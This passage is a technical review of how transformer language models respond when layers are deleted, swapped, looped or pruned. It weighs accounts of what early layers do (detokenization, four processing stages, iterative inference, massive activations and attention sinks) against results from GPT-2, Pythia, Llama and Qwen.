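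The exact values are uncertain because Garcia's figures conflict in two places. For the same top pairs, Garcia also lists an average over the two directions of around 0.001. If the worse direction scores 0.036, the average of two positive numbers must be at least 0.018, so the two figures must come from different calculations. The paper also puts every pair that includes the last layer above 2.0, which contradicts the statement that all neighbouring pairs except 0 and 1 are below 0.10. The contrast between layer 0 and the middle layers is far too large for these conflicts to matter, but the result for the last layer is unclear.

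In GPT-2, replacement and interchange give much the same picture. In two newer models of about 8 billion parameters, they don't.

| | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest replacement score | 0.171 | 0.005 |
| Lowest interchange score | 0.056 | 0.001 |
| Rise in perplexity, three layers removed by replacement score | 48.1% | 39.1% |
| Rise in perplexity, three layers removed by interchange score | 10.2% | 40.3% |

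The Llama scores cover only neighbouring pairs, while the Qwen scores cover pairs up to three layers apart and use more and longer prompts, so small differences between the columns mean little, but the overall pattern is clear. Most of Llama's middle layers can both swap places with another layer and replace one, whereas some of Qwen's can swap places fairly well but none can replace another.

Llama's middle layers are nonetheless no easier to remove. Taking out three of them raised perplexity by about 40% regardless of which score was used to choose them, compared with 10% for the best choice in Qwen. This is possible because, if $f$ and $g$ are the same, replacing one with the other changes nothing, but deleting one still removes about $f$ from the sum. Similar layers may be adding similar updates because the model's output depends on their total.

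Tolerance to swapping also holds mainly for nearby layers. In Qwen3-8B, the interchange score averaged 0.37 times the replacement score for neighbours, 0.79 times for layers two apart and 0.96 times for layers three apart. Swapping layers three apart is therefore about as harmful, on average, as replacement. This needn't conflict with the gradual decline that Sun and colleagues saw when they shuffled layers in Llama 2, because swapping distant layers also changes their order relative to the layers in between.

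The difference between the two scores seems to arise during training. Garcia measured neighbouring pairs of layers in five checkpoints from Pythia's training. In Pythia 410M, the average replacement score exceeded the average interchange score by 0.035 nats at the start and by 0.263 at the end. In Pythia 1.4B, the gap grew from 0.034 to 0.403, though not steadily. A few pairs account for much of this increase. In the larger model, the median gap at the end was only 0.067, while the largest, at the edge of the model, was 2.36. So most neighbours in Pythia 1.4B end up nearly as easy to overwrite as to swap, while a few become highly specialized.

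GPT-2 and the newer models handle position differently, so that difference was a plausible cause of the gap. Garcia trained pairs of small models that differed only in how they handle position and found no consistent difference in the gap. Switching off the position mechanism in Qwen3-8B didn't remove the gap either.

The cosine similarities that Lad and colleagues measured during swaps show the same distinction inside the model. If a component's output keeps its normal direction after a swap, this suggests that terms like $J_f\, g$ are small compared with $f$. If the output also points the same way as that of the component it displaced, and their lengths match, one component could replace the other. In the first half of Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, MLP outputs largely kept their normal direction and matched the direction of the outputs they displaced, while in the second half they largely kept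 their normal direction but did not match.

The scores for Pythia 1.4B are consistent with this. Garcia found that swapping neighbouring layers had the least effect at layers 19 and 20 of the model's 24, while overwriting had the least effect at layers 9 and 10. Attention in the second half of Pythia is an exception, because its outputs changed more when layers were swapped. This fits the high sensitivity of the late layers in Pythia 410M.

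### Running the same layers again

Overwriting a layer also removes the computation it performed. Looping avoids this by keeping every layer and sending the stream through some of them more than once. A second full pass through $f$ changes the stream from $x + f$ to $x + 2f + J_f f$. The error is again about $f$, as large as if the layer were missing.

Plain looping tends to hurt performance. In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) looped every possible stretch of layers in Google's Gemma 2 2B. Every loop lowered the model's accuracy on WinoGrande, some nearly to chance. Averaging the looped vectors with the normal ones removed this loss and raised the score from 68.75% to 69.53%, a gain smaller than the standard error of 1.3 points.

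Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, divide the update between the passes. With two passes that each add half, the stream becomes

$$x + \tfrac12 f(x) + \tfrac12 f\big(x+\tfrac12 f(x)\big) \approx x + f + \tfrac14 J_f f,$$

so the total stays close to normal if $J_f f$ is small. Applying this to layers 12–15 of the 28-layer Qwen3-1.7B raised its average score on 16 tasks by 0.55 points. Applying it to all 28 layers at once lowered the score by 27.7 points. That collapse doesn't single out layer 0, because the combined update of a whole model is far too large for the approximation to hold.

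Both groups got their best results near the middle of the model, but this is not a general rule. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, searched two Qwen3.5 models for the stretch of layers whose repetition gave the lowest perplexity, after correcting for overconfident predictions. The best stretch was eight layers at or near the start, layers 1–8 in the 4-billion-parameter model and layers 0–7 in the 9-billion-parameter one. Loops that began at layers 13–20 were worse than no loop. Borobia and colleagues had found that deleting layer 0 did considerable damage to a smaller model of the same family. If the larger models are similar, a first layer can be essential and still tolerate being run a second time, as long as it first runs in its usual place.

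The practical value of looping is doubtful. Sukthanker and Cameron found no significant gain on two mathematics benchmarks from adding such a loop to Qwen3-8B without training. Looping is still useful for studying what layers do, because it shows that a middle layer can run on its own output without breaking the model if the total update stays at its normal size. The main problem with repeating a layer is that later layers cannot handle the larger update.

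### Removing whole blocks

Removing several neighbouring layers is a harsher test than deleting one, and engineers do it to make models smaller and faster. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025) used the similarity between vectors at different depths to choose a block of layers, removed it, and repaired the model with a small amount of fine-tuning. In some models, scores on question-answering benchmarks fell little until as many as half of the layers had been removed.

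They suggest that training may make poor use of the deeper layers, or that the shallow layers may store most of the model's knowledge. Because fine-tuning came before the test, the result shows that the remaining layers could learn to work without the block, but not that the block did nothing before it was removed.

Sun and colleagues skipped middle layers of Llama 2 7B and then fine-tuned it on training questions from ARC. Fine-tuning improved its ARC score if they had skipped less than 30% of the model and lowered it if they had skipped more. They trained all the weights on one narrow task and always skipped a block at the centre, so the two studies are not directly comparable. Without fine-tuning, skipping a larger share of layers reduced the performance of the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 in much the same way.

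Deleting several layers together can also raise perplexity by more than the sum of the increases from deleting each one alone. In GPT-2 Medium, Garcia found that deleting layer 5, 13 or 15 alone raised perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% and 5.4% respectively, a total of 17%, but deleting all three raised it by 22.3%.

The effect is far stronger near the start of the model, where the pruning results bear directly on detokenization. Deleting layer 3 of GPT-2 Medium degraded performance by only 5.3%, and one pruning method ranked layers 2 and 3 as the two least important in the model. But deleting both degraded performance by 63.2%, compared with 11.8% for deleting layers 5 and 15. Apparently, each early layer can compensate for the loss of the other.

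Garcia's results for Llama-3.1-8B allow a cleaner comparison, because three of the deletions remove five consecutive layers each.

| Layers removed from Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 8.3 |
| 2–6 | 71.8 |
| 7–11 | 15.4 |
| 22–26 | 15.4 |

Layers 0 and 1 stayed in place in all of these runs, so the loss of the first layer can't explain the damage. Deleting layer 2 or layer 3 alone raised perplexity by only 20–24%. Llama's early layers therefore seem to share a function that the model needs and no single layer performs alone, as one would expect if the model joins tokens over several layers. But other shared functions would produce the same numbers, and because perplexity is averaged over all positions, it can't show whether the damage was greatest for split words.

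Qwen3-8B fits this account less well. Deleting layer 1 raised its perplexity by 23%, but deleting layer 6 raised it by 74%, compared with only 2.5% for layer 17. The replacement test also failed to give finite scores for three pairs of neighbouring layers (0 and 1, 5 and 6, and 6 and 7). Detokenization gives no reason to expect that one particular layer, several after the first, would be so hard to remove or replace.

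## From the pattern of damage to four stages of processing

Deleting and swapping layers shows where a model is fragile, but not what the fragile layers compute. Lad and colleagues propose that language models process text in four stages. They base this on the pattern of damage and several other measurements, which provide most of the support for the later stages.

| Stage | Proposed function | Place in the model | Main sign |
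|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins nearby tokens into words and names | First layers | Collapse after deletion or swapping |
| Feature engineering | Builds features of those words from context | Up to about the midpoint | Probes improve, but predictions hardly do |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidate next tokens | From about the midpoint | Neurons that promote particular tokens |
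| Residual sharpening | Removes leftover features and unlikely candidates | Last few layers | Neurons that suppress particular tokens |

"Ensembling" here means that many components each add a partial vote for the next token, so that no single vote is essential.

### Which steps the damage supports

The interventions support the argument's claims that later layers depend on something layer 0 adds and that the model relies far less on any single middle layer.

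Evidence for a separate final stage is mixed. Swapping the last two layers broke Pythia's predictions but not GPT-2's, and Belrose and colleagues found that deleting the last layer of Pythia 6.9B had almost no effect. The amount of damage also doesn't support dividing the middle layers into two stages, because it is low on both sides of the proposed boundary, as it would be if they formed a single stage.

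In the first stage, the damage and the proposed function also fall in different layers. The 2024 version treats catastrophic sensitivity as the sign of detokenization. That sensitivity appears in layer 0, but Lad and colleagues place the joining of tokens just after it. Their other evidence for this stage, such as the local attention of early layers, doesn't depend on damage.

### Features before predictions

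One way to look for stages without damaging the model is to ask whether its layers fall into groups. Lad and colleagues compared pairs of layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two layers arrange the same texts in the same way. They took the vector at the last token of each passage from the Pile. If the rows of $X$ are these vectors at one layer and the rows of $Y$ are the vectors at another, both with their averages subtracted, the basic form of the measure is

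$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The value is 1 if the passages have the same arrangement at both layers, even if one layer has rotated or uniformly stretched it, and close to 0 if the arrangements are unrelated. Lad and colleagues used a version that corrects for small samples.

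Comparing the layers showed blocks of similar layers. If the layers changed steadily through the model, their similarity would decrease smoothly with distance, so the blocks are some evidence of boundaries. They don't show what changes at a boundary, and the comparison used the last tokens of passages, which are a poor sample for studying words split into several tokens.

To test for word meaning, Lad and colleagues trained probes on Word-in-Context, a dataset for judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. "Bank", for example, has different senses in a sentence about money and one about a river. In all the model families, the probes' accuracy rose gradually, peaked around the middle layers and then fell.

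They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. Through the first half of the model, these early predictions had high entropy and a large KL divergence from the final ones. The middle layers therefore contained considerable information about meaning before the logit lens could read out much of a prediction.

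This is reasonable evidence for the order of the second and third stages, but weaker evidence for a boundary between the first and second. The probe's accuracy has no obvious jump at the depth where the model might have finished assembling words. A word like "bank" is also usually a single token, so the probe mainly tests whether the model has used context to choose the word's sense.

The logit lens can read a prediction only if the vector is already in the format that the output matrix is trained to decode. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues reduces this problem by correcting the vector with a matrix and an offset, which are learned for each layer to bring the early prediction as close as possible to the final one.

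Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to four models in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* and still found little specific information about the next token in the early layers. At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third at the final layer. Nearly 80% of these early predictions had changed by then.

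Gupta and colleagues interpret the common tokens as the model's first guesses. But the lens is trained to match the final prediction, so it will favour common tokens whenever the vector contains little useful information. The guesses may therefore come from the lens rather than the model. Either way, the result suggests that the logit lens was not simply missing well-formed predictions in the early layers.

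*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) found a similar separation between meaning and prediction. Linear probes for multiple-choice questions were most accurate at 25–75% of depth. Logit-lens accuracy on the same kinds of question stayed mostly flat in the larger models until 40–60% of depth, then rose sharply. Perplexity on Wikipedia text improved more steadily, so how much predictions appear to improve in the first half depends partly on the measure.

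### From candidates to a sharper prediction

The evidence for the third stage comes mainly from individual MLP neurons. When a neuron fires, it adds a fixed vector $w$ to the stream, scaled by how strongly it fires. Multiplying $w$ by the output matrix gives the neuron's direct effect on the score of every vocabulary entry. Lad and colleagues class the neuron as a *prediction* neuron if a few entries receive large positive values, and as a *suppression* neuron if a few receive large negative values. For example, they found both types for tokens ending in "ing".

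Prediction neurons become more common from about the midpoint of the network and peak near 85% of its depth. Their number then falls while suppression neurons increase sharply, and suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons in the last few layers.

These counts cover only direct effects on the output. A neuron in layer 3 might be essential to a prediction because it changes what layer 10 computes, yet this method would class it as neither type. The counts are good evidence that neurons begin to directly promote or suppress particular tokens in the second half of the model, but weaker evidence of ensembling, because they don't show that many neurons promote the same token on the same text. Lad and colleagues also cite as evidence of ensembling that the model tolerates the deletion of these layers, but it would also do so if each layer made only a small update.

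For the final stage, they found that MLP outputs become longer with depth and are longest in the last layers of all sixteen models. Length alone can mislead because the residual stream also grows. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts divided the length of each layer's contribution by the length of the stream it receives. In Llama 3.1 70B, this ratio dropped around the middle and rose again only in the last few layers, not throughout the second half.

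Lad and colleagues tested sharpening directly by repeating layers. In their main version, they ran each layer in a block of five neighbouring layers twice in a row. Doing this in the second half of the model consistently lowered the entropy of the final prediction.

Some of this would happen even without a special sharpening mechanism. Suppose the late layers favour one candidate, and repeating them doubles all the differences between the scores. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 would become about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and the entropy would fall from 1.16 to 0.51 bits. The drop would be the same whether the layers had promoted the top candidate or suppressed the others.

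However, repeating layers at 80–90% of depth also improved benchmark scores. This is harder to explain by greater confidence alone, because greater confidence would mostly leave the ranking of the answers unchanged.

### What the averages hide

Lad and colleagues caution that the boundaries between the four stages are approximate and that one layer may take part in several stages at once. They add that the stages describe averages over many tokens, and an individual token may follow a different path.

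Gupta and colleagues measured these differences by recording the earliest layer at which the tuned lens ranked the model's eventual prediction highly. Punctuation and function words such as determiners and prepositions reached a high rank in early layers, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took longer. When the answer to a factual question had several tokens, as in "New York City", the later tokens needed far fewer layers than the first.

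If different tokens settle at different depths, an average curve can look gradual even when each token settles abruptly. It can also place a boundary between stages at a depth that is typical of few tokens. Both problems also affect the first stage, because words that are a single token need no joining, while words split into several tokens may need different numbers of layers.

### Refinement by every layer

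According to the older *iterative inference* hypothesis, which researchers first developed for ResNets, every layer slightly improves the model's current prediction. This view doesn't require separate stages of processing.

Belrose and colleagues tested it in Pythia 6.9B. Let $\mathcal L(x)$ be the loss that would result from applying the output matrix directly to the stream $x$. If layer $\ell$ makes a small update $f_\ell(x_\ell)$, then

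$$\mathcal L(x_{\ell+1}) \approx \mathcal L(x_\ell) + \big\langle f_\ell(x_\ell),\, \nabla\mathcal L(x_\ell)\big\rangle .$$

The gradient $\nabla\mathcal L$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The last term is the inner product of the update with this gradient, and the loss falls when this term is negative. It was negative at least 95% of the time in every layer.

The cosine similarity between the update and the gradient never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude. A similarity of that size is far larger than chance would produce in a space with over eight million dimensions, where 95% of random pairs scored above −0.0006. But the part of the update lying along the gradient is still at most 5% of the update's length. Nearly all of each update could be doing something else, such as joining tokens or building features, while the update as a whole still reduces the loss a little.

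The approximation also assumes small updates, so it is least reliable at the start of the model, where layer 0's update can be very large.

Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024) also found in *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* that the stream follows a path of decreasing loss. They add that it settles at different rates depending on how uncertain the model is about the next token.

Iterative inference and specialized stages are compatible. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, describes gradual refinement and specialized circuits as "non-competing" hypotheses. Lad and colleagues place iterative refinement inside their second stage, citing the overlap between neighbouring MLPs in the first half of the model. The evidence counts only against a stronger version of iterative inference, in which all layers do the same kind of work. If that were true,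 we would not expect the collapse at layer 0 or the change in MLPs halfway through.

### Two halves

Csordás and colleagues divide the model at the midpoint. Their main evidence comes from Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten GSM8K math problems. They skipped one layer at the earlier positions of a prompt and measured what changed at the later positions. The effect was large when the layer was in the first half of the model and almost zero when it was in the second half, apart from some layers at the very top.

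The later layers still mattered for the prediction at the same position. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the first half of the layers gathers information that other positions can use, while the second half refines the current prediction. This is consistent with logit lens results, in which the predictions begin to approach the final ones at about the same depth.

They also measured the cosine similarity between each layer's update and the residual stream it is added to. A layer with a positive value strengthens features already in the stream, one with a negative value erases some of them, and one with a value near zero writes new ones. The first layer's value was near zero. The next layers mostly strengthened existing features, the rest of the first half mostly erased them, and the value turned sharply positive again at the midpoint.

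Csordás and colleagues take the near-zero value as a sign that the first layer mixes in neighbouring tokens. This would fit detokenization, but an MLP that looked up new facts about a single token could also produce a near-zero value, because it would add something unrelated to that token's embedding.

In another test, the researchers replaced the vector at one position with an uninformative average and checked whether the answer changed. In arithmetic problems, the vectors at all token positions remained important until about the middle of the model, long after the first few layers. The model may not depend on the raw tokens that late, because by then the vector at a number's position could represent the number's value.

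Gupta and colleagues found a related change with activation patching. They copied the vector at the answer position from a question about sentiment into the same layer of a run on an MMLU question. When they did this in an early layer, Pythia 6.9B still answered with one of the letters A to D, but when they did it after a transition layer, it answered "positive" or "negative". The vector evidently determined the set of possible answers by that depth. When the vector was copied before the transition, later layers could still replace the copied information with information from the MMLU question.

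The two groups differ on whether easier problems need fewer layers. Csordás and colleagues found no tendency for harder math problems or longer chains of facts to use deeper layers, while Gupta and colleagues found that easy tokens settle in earlier layers. These findings could both be right because the groups used different measures. A prediction can become readable early while the model keeps using the same layers for information that later positions need.

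The division into halves also has an exception in Qwen 3 32B, whose early layers seemed to collect information without building on each other's results from earlier positions. Layers began building on each other in this way only around layer 40. Early detokenization could still occur in this model, since attention in layer 0 can fetch the neighbouring pieces of a word directly from their embeddings. But if joining tokens required a chain of several early layers, we would expect those layers to depend on each other more.

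### Three phases around the first token

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues instead draw their boundaries from the vector at the first position of the text. In many models, a few entries of this vector suddenly become enormous, usually within the first six layers, and the vector's length grows by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. These entries are called massive activations. At about the same depth, many attention heads begin to direct much of their attention to the first token, regardless of what that token means, which makes it an *attention sink*.

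They propose three phases. In roughly the first 20% of the layers, attention is diffuse and mixes information widely between tokens. From 20% to 85% of depth, attention sinks limit this mixing and the representation is "compressed". In the last 15%, the vectors become more equal in length and attention focuses on particular positions, such as the previous token.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measure compression by treating the vectors for all the tokens in a text as one matrix and calculating how evenly its total squared length is spread over different directions. If the first vector has squared length $M$ and the squared lengths of the others add up to $R$, a single direction must account for at least $M/(M+R)$ of the total. For example, if the first vector in a text of 100 tokens has length 1,000 and the rest have length 1, one direction accounts for at least 99.99% of the total, whatever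 the other 99 vectors represent.

So the measure can fall sharply without any change in the vectors for words. When the researchers removed only the layer 0 MLP's contribution to the first token in Llama 3 8B, both the compression and the sinks disappeared.

Another measure suggests the opposite. Kowshik and Loftus (2024), in *Transformer Stages*, summarize work by Emily Cheng and colleagues, who estimated how many dimensions the representations locally occupy. This number peaked in the middle layers, where meaning and syntax became easier to decode and surface features became harder to decode. The middle layers can therefore look compressed or expanded, depending on the measure.

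The label "halted mixing" is also too strong. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues count a head as a sink if it gives the first token at least 30% of its attention on average, which leaves up to 70% for other tokens. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that mixing often peaks early, but Llama models can also mix strongly in their middle layers.

### Where the accounts differ about the early layers

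| Account | Work of the earliest layers | First boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Four stages | Joining nearby tokens | Early, at no exact layer |
| Iterative inference | Refinement, as in later layers | None |
| Two halves | Mixing in neighbouring tokens, then gathering context | About the midpoint |
| Three phases | Mixing information widely | Between the first layer and 20% of depth |

The three accounts that draw boundaries between layers agree that early layers move information between tokens. They disagree more about which change should count as a boundary than about the data. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues find that multiple-choice accuracy starts to rise around the midpoint, but they don't begin a new phase there because the massive activations don't change. Lad and colleagues begin a new stage at that point because the neurons change. The accounts almost agree near the end, since prediction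 neurons peak at about the depth where the last of the three phases begins.

The two accounts differ more on what kind of mixing happens first. Joining the pieces of a word requires attention to a few nearby tokens, while the three-phase account describes broad attention. Lad and colleagues found that early layers give a larger share of attention to the previous five tokens than later layers do, but attention sinks in the later layers could produce part of that difference. At the hundredth position, a head that attends evenly to every token gives 5% to the previous five. A head that gives 90% to the first token and spreads the rest evenly gives them only about 0.5%. If the first head were in an early layer and the second in a later one, the early head would appear more local even though neither favors nearby tokens.

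The length of the early region is a better way to separate the accounts. Busigin and Pinter found that detokenization takes one to five layers in models that handle position inside attention, such as Llama, and five to ten in models that add a learned position vector at the input, such as GPT-2. Other partitions scale with model depth. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) uses the cosine similarity between layers to identify three phases, and the first ends at a quarter of depth in all three architectures it covers. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from the layers of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to those of the 14-billion-parameter version and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best, though they tested only this pair.

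These estimates are hard to tell apart in Pythia 410M, because a quarter of its 24 layers is six and massive activations appear at layer 5. In Llama 3.1 70B, a quarter of the 80 layers is 20. If detokenization still takes at most five layers there, most of those 20 must be doing something else. Llama 3 8B is a problem for the three-phase account because its massive activations appear at layer 0, so any joining of tokens after that layer would fall in the phase that supposedly limits mixing.

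## Other reasons why the first layers are fragile

Deleting a layer shows that the rest of the model depends on it, but not which of its functions the model needs. Layer 0 could be indispensable even in a model that never combined the tokens of a word. There are at least five other explanations for its fragility, and more than one may apply to the same model.

### What deleting layer 0 removes

The output of layer 0 at position $i$ is the sum of three parts:

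$$f_0(x)_i = \mu + m(t_i) + c_i .$$

Here $\mu$ is the layer's average output over a large sample of text, and $m(t_i)$ is the average output for the token $t_i$ minus $\mu$. The remainder, $c_i$, varies with the context. Suppose layer 0's output in one channel is 13 or 11 for one token, depending on the context, and 9 or 7 for another. If all four cases are equally common, $\mu$ is 10, $m$ is 2 for the first token and −2 for the second, and $c$ is 1 or −1.

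Joining word pieces requires information about neighbouring tokens, which is mainly in $c_i$. Zero ablation removes all three parts, so in the example it changes the channel by 7 to 13, although the context accounts for only 1. Mean ablation keeps $\mu$ and changes the channel by 1 to 3. Replacing each output with the average for its own token would also keep $m(t_i)$ and change the channel by exactly 1.

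This last method could give a misleading result if a piece such as `astern` nearly always ends the same few words. The piece's average output would then already contain much of what the context would supply, so removing $c_i$ would do little harm even if layer 0 joined tokens. Pieces that end many different words, such as `ing`, would make a fairer test.

### Layer 0 as a second embedding table

In 2024, Lad and colleagues suggested that layer 0 acts more like an "extension of the embedding" than an ordinary layer. On this view, layer 0 converts each token's vector into a format that the later layers can use, so deleting it leaves them with vectors in the wrong format. The damage would be as great for a whole word such as "technology" as for the last piece of a split word, so we could learn little from it about how the model joins tokens.

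They inferred this role from the damage, so the damage can't also serve as independent support for it. Their other argument comes from the architecture. In Pythia's parallel design, the MLP in layer 0 receives only the current token's embedding, with no information about position. The MLP's output for a given token is therefore the same vector wherever the token appears, and its $c_i$ is zero. One could compute this vector once for each of the roughly 50,000 vocabulary entries and replace the MLP with a lookup table without changing the model's predictions.

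Layer 0 doesn't process each token entirely in isolation. In every model family, its attention heads read other tokens. Kamoda and colleagues found, for example, that one such head in GPT-2 links `tarian` with `Liber`. In GPT-2 and Llama, the MLP runs after attention, so its input also contains information from other positions.

Lad and colleagues seem to accept that layer 0 uses more than the current token, because they also attribute the damage to the network being blind to the immediate context without it. A layer that depended only on the current token could not supply that context. "Blind" is slightly too strong, since attention in layer 1 can still reach the neighbouring positions. But those positions hold only bare embeddings, and the query is also computed from a bare embedding, so attention may fail to pick out the right neighbours.

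Lad and colleagues also compared the lengths of the vectors that attention and the MLP write. Attention's vectors were longer in the first few layers, and its share fell in later ones. This fits poorly with the idea that early layers mainly reformat single tokens. Reformatting could still cause most of the collapse after deletion, because the length of an output doesn't measure how much later layers depend on it.

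### Inputs unlike those in training

Deleting a layer also gives the later layers inputs that they never received in training. This happens with any layer, so it can explain why layer 0 is especially fragile only if deleting layer 0 makes those inputs more unfamiliar than deleting other layers does.

The first layers may also be fragile because they change the format of the vectors more than middle layers do. Belrose and colleagues found that a tuned lens trained for one layer of Pythia 12B usually works on nearby layers with only a modest rise in loss, so neighbouring layers must use similar formats. When someone deletes a middle layer, the next one therefore receives something close to its usual input. Without layer 0, layer 1 receives bare embeddings instead. The grouping of vectors in Llama 2 13B, where layer 0 was separate from layers 1–3, also gives this explanation some support.

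Setting an output to zero can make the mismatch worse. Suppose every vector that leaves layer 0 has a value near 50 in some channel. The value carries no information about the text, but later layers may rely on it as a constant offset. Setting it to zero would then raise the loss and make the channel look important. To avoid this problem, Belrose and colleagues used average values instead of zeros in their ablations. They removed single directions from the stream, not whole layers, but the same reasoning applies to $\mu$.

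If mean ablation of layer 0 did far less damage than zero ablation, then much of the collapse would come from losing the layer's average output. Lad and colleagues used only zero ablation, so their experiments can't test this.

Mean ablation also gives layer 1 inputs it never received in training, because it adds the same update at every position, whatever the token. Massive activations distort the average too. If layer 0 writes a value of 1,000 at the first of 100 positions and nothing elsewhere, the average is 10. Mean ablation then replaces the first token's 1,000 with 10 and gives every other token 10 instead of 0. Averaging separately for each position avoids this distortion.

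Retraining the model briefly without layer 0 wouldn't show why deleting it harms the model, because the later layers might either adapt to bare embeddings or learn to do layer 0's work.

### Large updates and long paths

Early updates can be large compared with the vectors they are added to. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 0's update is about twice as long. Because each layer normalizes its input, the direction of the stream matters more than its length. Deleting an update at right angles to the stream turns the result by 63 degrees if the update is twice as long as the stream, and by 27 degrees if it is half as long. Csordás and colleagues found that the first layer's update in Llama 3.1 70B is close to a right angle to the stream.

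An error at the start also passes through every later layer. A small error $\delta$ in the input of layer $k$ comes out as roughly $\delta + J_k\delta$, where $J_k$ is the layer's Jacobian. If each layer enlarged errors by 5%, an error from layer 0 of a 32-layer model would grow by a factor of 4.5 before the output, and one from layer 15 by a factor of 2.2.

An error from layer 1 would grow by a factor of 4.3, almost as much as one from layer 0. The number of layers an error passes through therefore predicts a gradual decline in damage with depth, so it can't explain why Pythia 6.9B fails without layer 0 but hardly changes without layer 1. The size of the update could explain the sudden drop, if layer 0's update is much larger than layer 1's.

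In *First Attentions Last*, Kim, Na and colleagues (2025) studied which attention outputs matter most, in order to design a transformer that is cheaper to train. For each layer, they measured the gradient of the loss at the attention output, which shows how strongly the loss responds to a small change there. In GPT-2, the first layer's gradient was the largest. In Llama 2 7B, it was 5.9 times the average for the other layers, and in CodeLlama 34B, a related model for writing programs, it was 7.0 times.

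Part of this difference may arise because the vectors in the stream are short at the start of the model. The gradients of the later layers also vary widely. In both Llama models their standard deviation is larger than their mean, so at least a few later layers must have gradients well above the average.

A large update is compatible with detokenization, since a layer that joined tokens might well need to change the residual stream a great deal. But the size of the update can explain why removing layer 0 does more damage than removing layer 10, even if the two do equally important work. The amount of damage is therefore a poor measure of how important a layer's computation is.

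### Massive activations and attention sinks

Early layers also produce the massive activations at the first token that accompany attention sinks. If deleting a layer prevents these activations, attention may go wrong throughout the rest of the model even if no information about words is lost.

The weights in an attention head must add up to one, so a head cannot attend to nothing. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe how a head can use the first token as a sink instead. The head attends to that token, copies a vector close to zero from it, and so adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to the first token and 10% to the others. If the first token stopped attracting attention, the other weights would grow tenfold, and the head would write about ten times as much.

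In Llama 3 8B, at least 85% of the heads in the affected layers normally act as sinks, but none did when their ablation removed only the output of layer 0's MLP at the first position. Deleting all of layer 0 also removes this output.

The effect on predictions depends on how one alters the activations. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) cites earlier work by Mingjie Sun and colleagues in which setting just the few largest activations to zero made trained models collapse.

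A milder intervention can slightly improve performance. In a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026, *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*) masked some of the channels in attention's input that normalization amplifies most. This weakened the sinks without eliminating them, and the average score on five benchmarks rose from 64.4 to 64.9 without further training.

A model can also learn to work without massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that design choices can suppress either massive activations or attention sinks without making language modelling worse. It describes the close link between the two as largely a by-product of where current transformers apply normalization.

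Vemula disagrees and argues that massive activations probably serve a function. The evidence comes from small models (160 and 290 million parameters) with two residual streams. Layers can overwrite one stream freely, while the other is protected and supplies the final prediction. The protected stream still developed outliers, concentrated at the first token. They would not be expected there if massive activations arose only because a single stream has to serve both purposes.

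Two other results in the same experiment weaken this argument. An ordinary 290-million-parameter model showed almost no concentration at the first token (a ratio of 1.01, where 1 is neutral), so the protected stream had not simply rebuilt what ordinary models of that size have. Normalizing the queries and keys in a third model made the outliers much weaker and kept them away from the first token, but perplexity was about the same. So a trained model may depend heavily on massive activations even though another model could learn to predict equally well without them. Deletion tests only the trained model's dependence on them, because it alters the model after training.

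Layer 0's fragility is hard to explain by massive activations, because they usually appear in a later layer. The Llama 2 and Qwen figures below come from *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, and the other two come from Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues.

| Model | Number of layers | Massive activations appear in |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | Layer 0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | Layer 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | Layers 3 and 4 |
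| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | Layer 4 |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | Layer 5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | Layer 6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | Layer 6 |

If losing massive activations caused the collapse, the layer that creates them should be among the most fragile. Pythia doesn't seem to fit, because Belrose and colleagues found that deleting any layer after layer 0 of Pythia 6.9B had almost no effect. However, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that Pythia 410M builds them up in several stages, with contributions from layer 0 and layers 5–7. If the larger model does the same, the remaining stages might make up for the loss of one.

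Massive activations are a much better explanation for Qwen3 8B. They arise in layer 6, which Garcia found unexpectedly hard to remove or replace. Losing them would explain that difficulty, but not why the replacement test also failed for layers 0 and 1.

Layer 0 could also matter indirectly, by preparing the first token's vector for the layer that creates the massive activation. In Llama 2 7B, that layer's MLP strongly amplifies inputs that point in one particular direction, $s$. For an input $h$, it writes approximately

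$$\lambda\,(s\cdot h)^2$$

into each affected channel, where $\lambda$ is a large number specific to that channel. Because of the square, an input with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to $s$ produces a value 324 times as large as an input of the same length with a similarity of 0.05. Deleting layer 0 might turn the first token's vector away from $s$ and so prevent the massive activation from forming in layer 1.

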